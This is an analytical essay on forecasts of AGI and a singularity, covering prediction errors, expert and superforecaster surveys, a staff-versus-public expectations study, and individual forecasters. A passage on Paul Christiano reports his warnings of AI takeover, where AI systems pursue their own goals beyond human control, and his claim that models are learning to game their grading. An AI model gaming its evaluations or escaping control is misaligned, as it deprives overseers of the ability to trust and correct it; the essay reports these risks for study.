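Todd says he made these mistakes because he expected progress to fall partway back to its slower rate from before 2024 and because he underestimated how quickly low benchmark scores can rise. For example, suppose an AI starts with a score of 2%, and the ratio of its right answers to its wrong ones doubles every three months. Its score rises by only about two percentage points in the first three months. A forecaster who expected the same gain every three months would predict 22% after two and a half years, but the AI would score 95%.

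Many forecasts were wrong for the same reasons, so a long list of misses is weaker evidence than it looks. If ten forecasters all assume that a trend will slow, and it doesn't, their ten errors come from one mistaken assumption. A forecasting record is also most informative about similar measures. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews a 2021 essay in which Kokotajlo described the world of 2026. His technical predictions largely came true, including chatbots that write notes to themselves and, later, agents, but most of his political and cultural ones did not. Someone who predicts benchmark scores well may therefore be no better than others at predicting whether governments will slow AI down.

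A missed date counts heavily against the model that produced it but only weakly against the idea that a singularity will eventually come. Suppose someone in 1966 gave a 50% chance that it would never come and spread the other 50% evenly over the next hundred years. After 60 years without a singularity, and with no other evidence, their probability that it will never come should rise to 71%. Accounting for how much AI has improved since 1966 could lower that figure.

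Progress that runs ahead of a forecast does not show that the forecast's endpoint is right either. In 1980, world population was more than 10% above the level predicted by von Foerster's formula, which put a singularity in 2026. The growth rate was a better guide, and it had already fallen to about 1.8% a year, while the formula required 2.1% and rising.

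## Surveys of experts and forecasters

Nobody can check a forecast of the singularity until its date has passed, so people often ask experts whether one is coming. An expert may have separate views on whether advanced AI will arrive, if so when, and how fast progress will be afterward. Surveys have collected far more answers about dates than about the other two questions.

### Machine-learning researchers

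AI Impacts, the group that studied sudden jumps in technology, has surveyed machine-learning researchers several times. Its October 2023 survey drew responses from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, about 15% of those it contacted. Most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, but people with strong views about the future of AI may still have been more willing to answer.

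AI Impacts asked researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when they would be able to do the same in every occupation. It told them to consider feasibility, not adoption. The table shows the years by which the researchers gave each milestone a 50% chance.

| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
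| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, and the date for occupations should not be later than the date for tasks. In 2023 it was 69 years later. Perhaps the word "occupation" makes people picture a particular surgeon or teacher and think of more obstacles. Citing only one of the two dates can make the same experts seem either to expect full automation soon or to be very skeptical of it.

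Both questions also assumed that science would continue without major disruption, an assumption similar to Chalmers's condition "absent defeaters". The 2047 date therefore does not account for the chance that war, regulation or some other event stops the research.

AI Impacts also asked about the argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. A little over half of those who answered gave the argument at least roughly an even chance of being broadly correct. That is substantial support for an intelligence explosion, but the argument assumes that AI already does nearly all the research.

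### Arrival and timing in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, and superforecasters. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most of the superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a US government forecasting tournament. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of the panel's eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

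The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional from 2025 on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Running the system can cost at most five times as much as human labor.

The panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed. They then gave the year they expected this to happen, assuming it did. The median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

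People often repeat only those years, but they are conditional on AGI arriving this century, so using them to show that AGI is only a matter of time is circular. The first question bears on whether AGI will arrive, and the median answer was 80% in both groups.

Multiplying the two answers gives only a rough overall chance for each date, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. The last column shows what the chances would be if AGI had a constant 2.2% chance of arriving each year from 2026, if it hasn't already.

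| By | Experts, if AGI arrives before 2100 | Experts, overall | Constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% | 25% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% | 41% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% | 57% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% | 80% |

On these figures, the overall chance reaches 50% around 2057, seven years after the date that people usually quote.

The constant hazard fits the experts' answers fairly well, and if it continued forever, AGI would be certain to arrive eventually. But a hazard that falls to zero in 2100 fits the answers just as well, and it would leave a 20% chance that AGI never arrives. The panelists did not have to choose between these possibilities because the question stopped at 2100. Some of the remaining 20% may come from people who expect AGI but doubt that most of the panel would agree it had arrived.

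Superforecasters were no more cautious than experts about short-term progress either. Asked when AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours, the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

The panel's closest question to the singularity was how much AI will have changed society by 2040. Answers used a scale by the statistician Nate Silver that puts electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Experts on average gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. Superforecasters gave 8.5% to level 10. Vinge had compared the singularity to the step from animals to humans, which corresponds to level 10, so experts consider a change of that size by 2040 possible but unlikely. The scale measures only the size of the change, so a society could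 reach level 10 without self-improving AI.

There is much less survey evidence on how fast AI would improve once it could automate AI research. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey that METR ran with the Forecasting Research Institute, in which 8 experts and 10 superforecasters predicted acceleration under several hypothetical conditions. This sample can show where informed forecasters disagree, but it is too small to establish what experts in general think.

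### Anthropic's staff and the US public

People who build AI expect much more from it than the public does. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked US adults and Anthropic staff mostly the same questions. They listed eight tasks, from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery, and asked when AI would be able to do each as well as a skilled professional. The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do, but 91% of staff expected it to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults.

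A Korean summary by Park (2026), *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, describes the samples. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults from 11 to 23 August 2026 through an opt-in online panel and weighted the answers to match the US population. Anthropic polled 1,334 employees from 9 to 12 August and did not weight their answers. The summary gives no response rate for either survey.

Depending on the question, 12% to 21% of the public answered "don't know", and the researchers left those answers out. If they were included, the share of all adults who expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 would be between 31% and 34%. Employees could not answer "don't know", though they could skip a question.

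On average, employed US adults expected AI to be able to do 28% of their own work by 2030, while Anthropic's staff expected 75%. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their work also expected higher unemployment, and the increase was about the same in each group. Sacher and colleagues conclude that the groups disagree much more about what AI will be able to do than about how the labor market works.

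Sacher and colleagues then put each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model. The median result for growth in US output in 2030 was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for staff. These figures depend on the model's economic assumptions as well as the respondents' answers. Even at 17.1% a year, the economy would take over four years to double, which would be extraordinary by historical standards but still only exponential growth.

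Anthropic's staff may know something the public doesn't, since they use the newest models every day and many do the kind of work AI is best at. They may also have been optimistic about AI before they chose to work at an AI company. The survey cannot separate these two explanations.

### Patel, Erdil and Christiano

Surveys rarely explain why people hold their views, so it helps to look at a few individuals who have given their reasons at length.

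Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In November, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to match or beat the best human experts in every field by 2030.

The main reason was mathematics. In 2024 the models could barely solve any problems from a high-school competition, and by the fall of 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel discusses Ord's objection that AI has become good at proofs, but there is very little evidence that it can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that this ability matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, but an AI laboratory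 mostly wants a method that improves training, even if nobody knows why it works. Extensive trial and error, with ideas borrowed from neighboring fields, could therefore be enough.

The reply is persuasive for improvements that show up in small experiments that need little compute. It is weaker for those that appear only at full scale, because a full-scale training run ties up many chips, whereas checking a formal proof takes little compute.

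In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), a reader who uses AI at work reports seeing nothing like the progress Patel describes. Patel agrees that current models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less useful, and rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar work. Patel's forecast relies on AI research being easier to automate than most office jobs.

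Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median forecast of 2040 for full automation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives a 10% to 20% chance of a software-only singularity in the next three years. In this scenario, feedback from better software continues until perhaps ten years of progress fit into six months. Erdil thinks the evidence that the feedback would last that long is too thin to justify a higher probability.

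Kokotajlo, the other guest, puts the chance above 50%. As in his written forecasts, he expects automated AI research around 2027. He thinks today's weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, will disappear quickly afterward. Both guests said the difference between their probabilities was not huge. Erdil would move from 20% to 50% after one new finding that was four times as likely if an explosion was coming as if it wasn't.

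Erdil expects considerable progress before his median date of 2040. For 2027, he predicts AI that can beat any video game sold on Steam and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

Paul Christiano helped invent the technique of training AI on human feedback and joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. In November he opened a series of lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop them. Part of his reasoning is that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). He also told the audience that recent months had looked roughly as he would expect shortly before something really bad happened (Gibbs, 2026,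 *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*).

News reports have quoted several of his probabilities, which are easy to confuse:

| Event | Period | Probability | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI powerful enough to overthrow the government | One year | 1 in 3 | Nobody slows AI development |
| AI takeover | One year | About 10% | None reported |
| AI takeover | Three years | Nearly 50% | Laboratories take no proactive steps |

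The first figure comes from Patel's summary of a podcast with Christiano, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. The second is in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, and the third is in EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026). Only the first is about when superintelligence will arrive. Someone sure it would arrive next year could still give a 10% chance of a takeover if they thought people would probably keep control of it.

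### Selection, wording and shared information

Survey results depend heavily on who answers. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that people who chose to take an open forecasting survey for 2025 gave a median date of 2030 for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task. That is 20 years before the expert panel's date, even though the panel's definition of AGI is in some ways easier to meet. People who expect AGI soon are probably more likely to volunteer to forecast benchmark scores.

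The wording of a question can also change what its answers mean. In an early survey, the expert panel considered slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the question asked what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid" in 2030, but the survey report treated the answers as probabilities of rapid progress. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 10% chance. She expects every panelist to choose "rapid" if it happens, and a quarter of them to choose it even if it doesn't. Her correct answer is then 32.5%, more than three times her probability of rapid progress. The organizers corrected the description but maintained that the problem did not affect their main findings.

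Experts also revise their views quickly, and often together. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks public forecasts by individuals. During 2025, only one forecaster, Benjamin Todd, moved to an earlier date. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their forecast moved it earlier. Ten forecasters revising independently, each equally likely to go either way, would all move in the same direction only about once in 500 times. But forecasters read the same benchmark results and each other's essays, so their revisions are not independent.

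The larger panel's forecasts have been steadier. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered the question about AI's impact on society in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast. The average forecast rose by 0.2 levels among experts and 0.39 among superforecasters.

Nobody has a scored record of forecasting when AGI will arrive, and records on nearer questions don't settle who is right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with people who expected it later. The second group did slightly better on questions about 2025, but the difference was not statistically significant. Superforecasters earned their title mostly on geopolitical questions, and experts can misjudge even their own field. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters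 Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected AI to score 33% on a hard programming test by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached that score on one set of the test's problems soon after the survey closed.

### Stages and inevitability in the answers

Survey writers usually choose the stages. AI Impacts asked for a date by which machines can do everything, and the expert panel had to pick among three scenarios, with no option to reject them all. Such answers can't show whether respondents would have described AI progress as a series of stages without prompting. The 69-year gap between the forecasts for tasks and for occupations suggests that many researchers have no settled idea of a human-level stage.

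Individual forecasters differ in how well their predictions fit a stage model. Kokotajlo and Patel reason in stages, and expect automated AI research first and expert ability in every field soon after. Erdil's predictions fit less well, since he expects AI to master video games and laundry more than a decade before it can do all human work.

Nearly everyone in these surveys expects AI to become more capable, but that agreement does not amount to near-certainty about the endpoint. Suppose two experts each start out giving AGI this century a 50% chance, then find evidence that raises their estimate to 80%. If their evidence is independent, someone who learns of both findings should be 94% confident. If both experts read the same report, that person should be only 80% confident, no matter how many other experts have read it.

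Some of the people who give the earliest dates also reject inevitability most clearly. Kokotajlo expects people to lose control of AI unless they substantially slow down the companies building it. Christiano wants laboratories to stop working on better algorithms until they can handle the results safely. Constantin reports him as saying "they should stop that right now".
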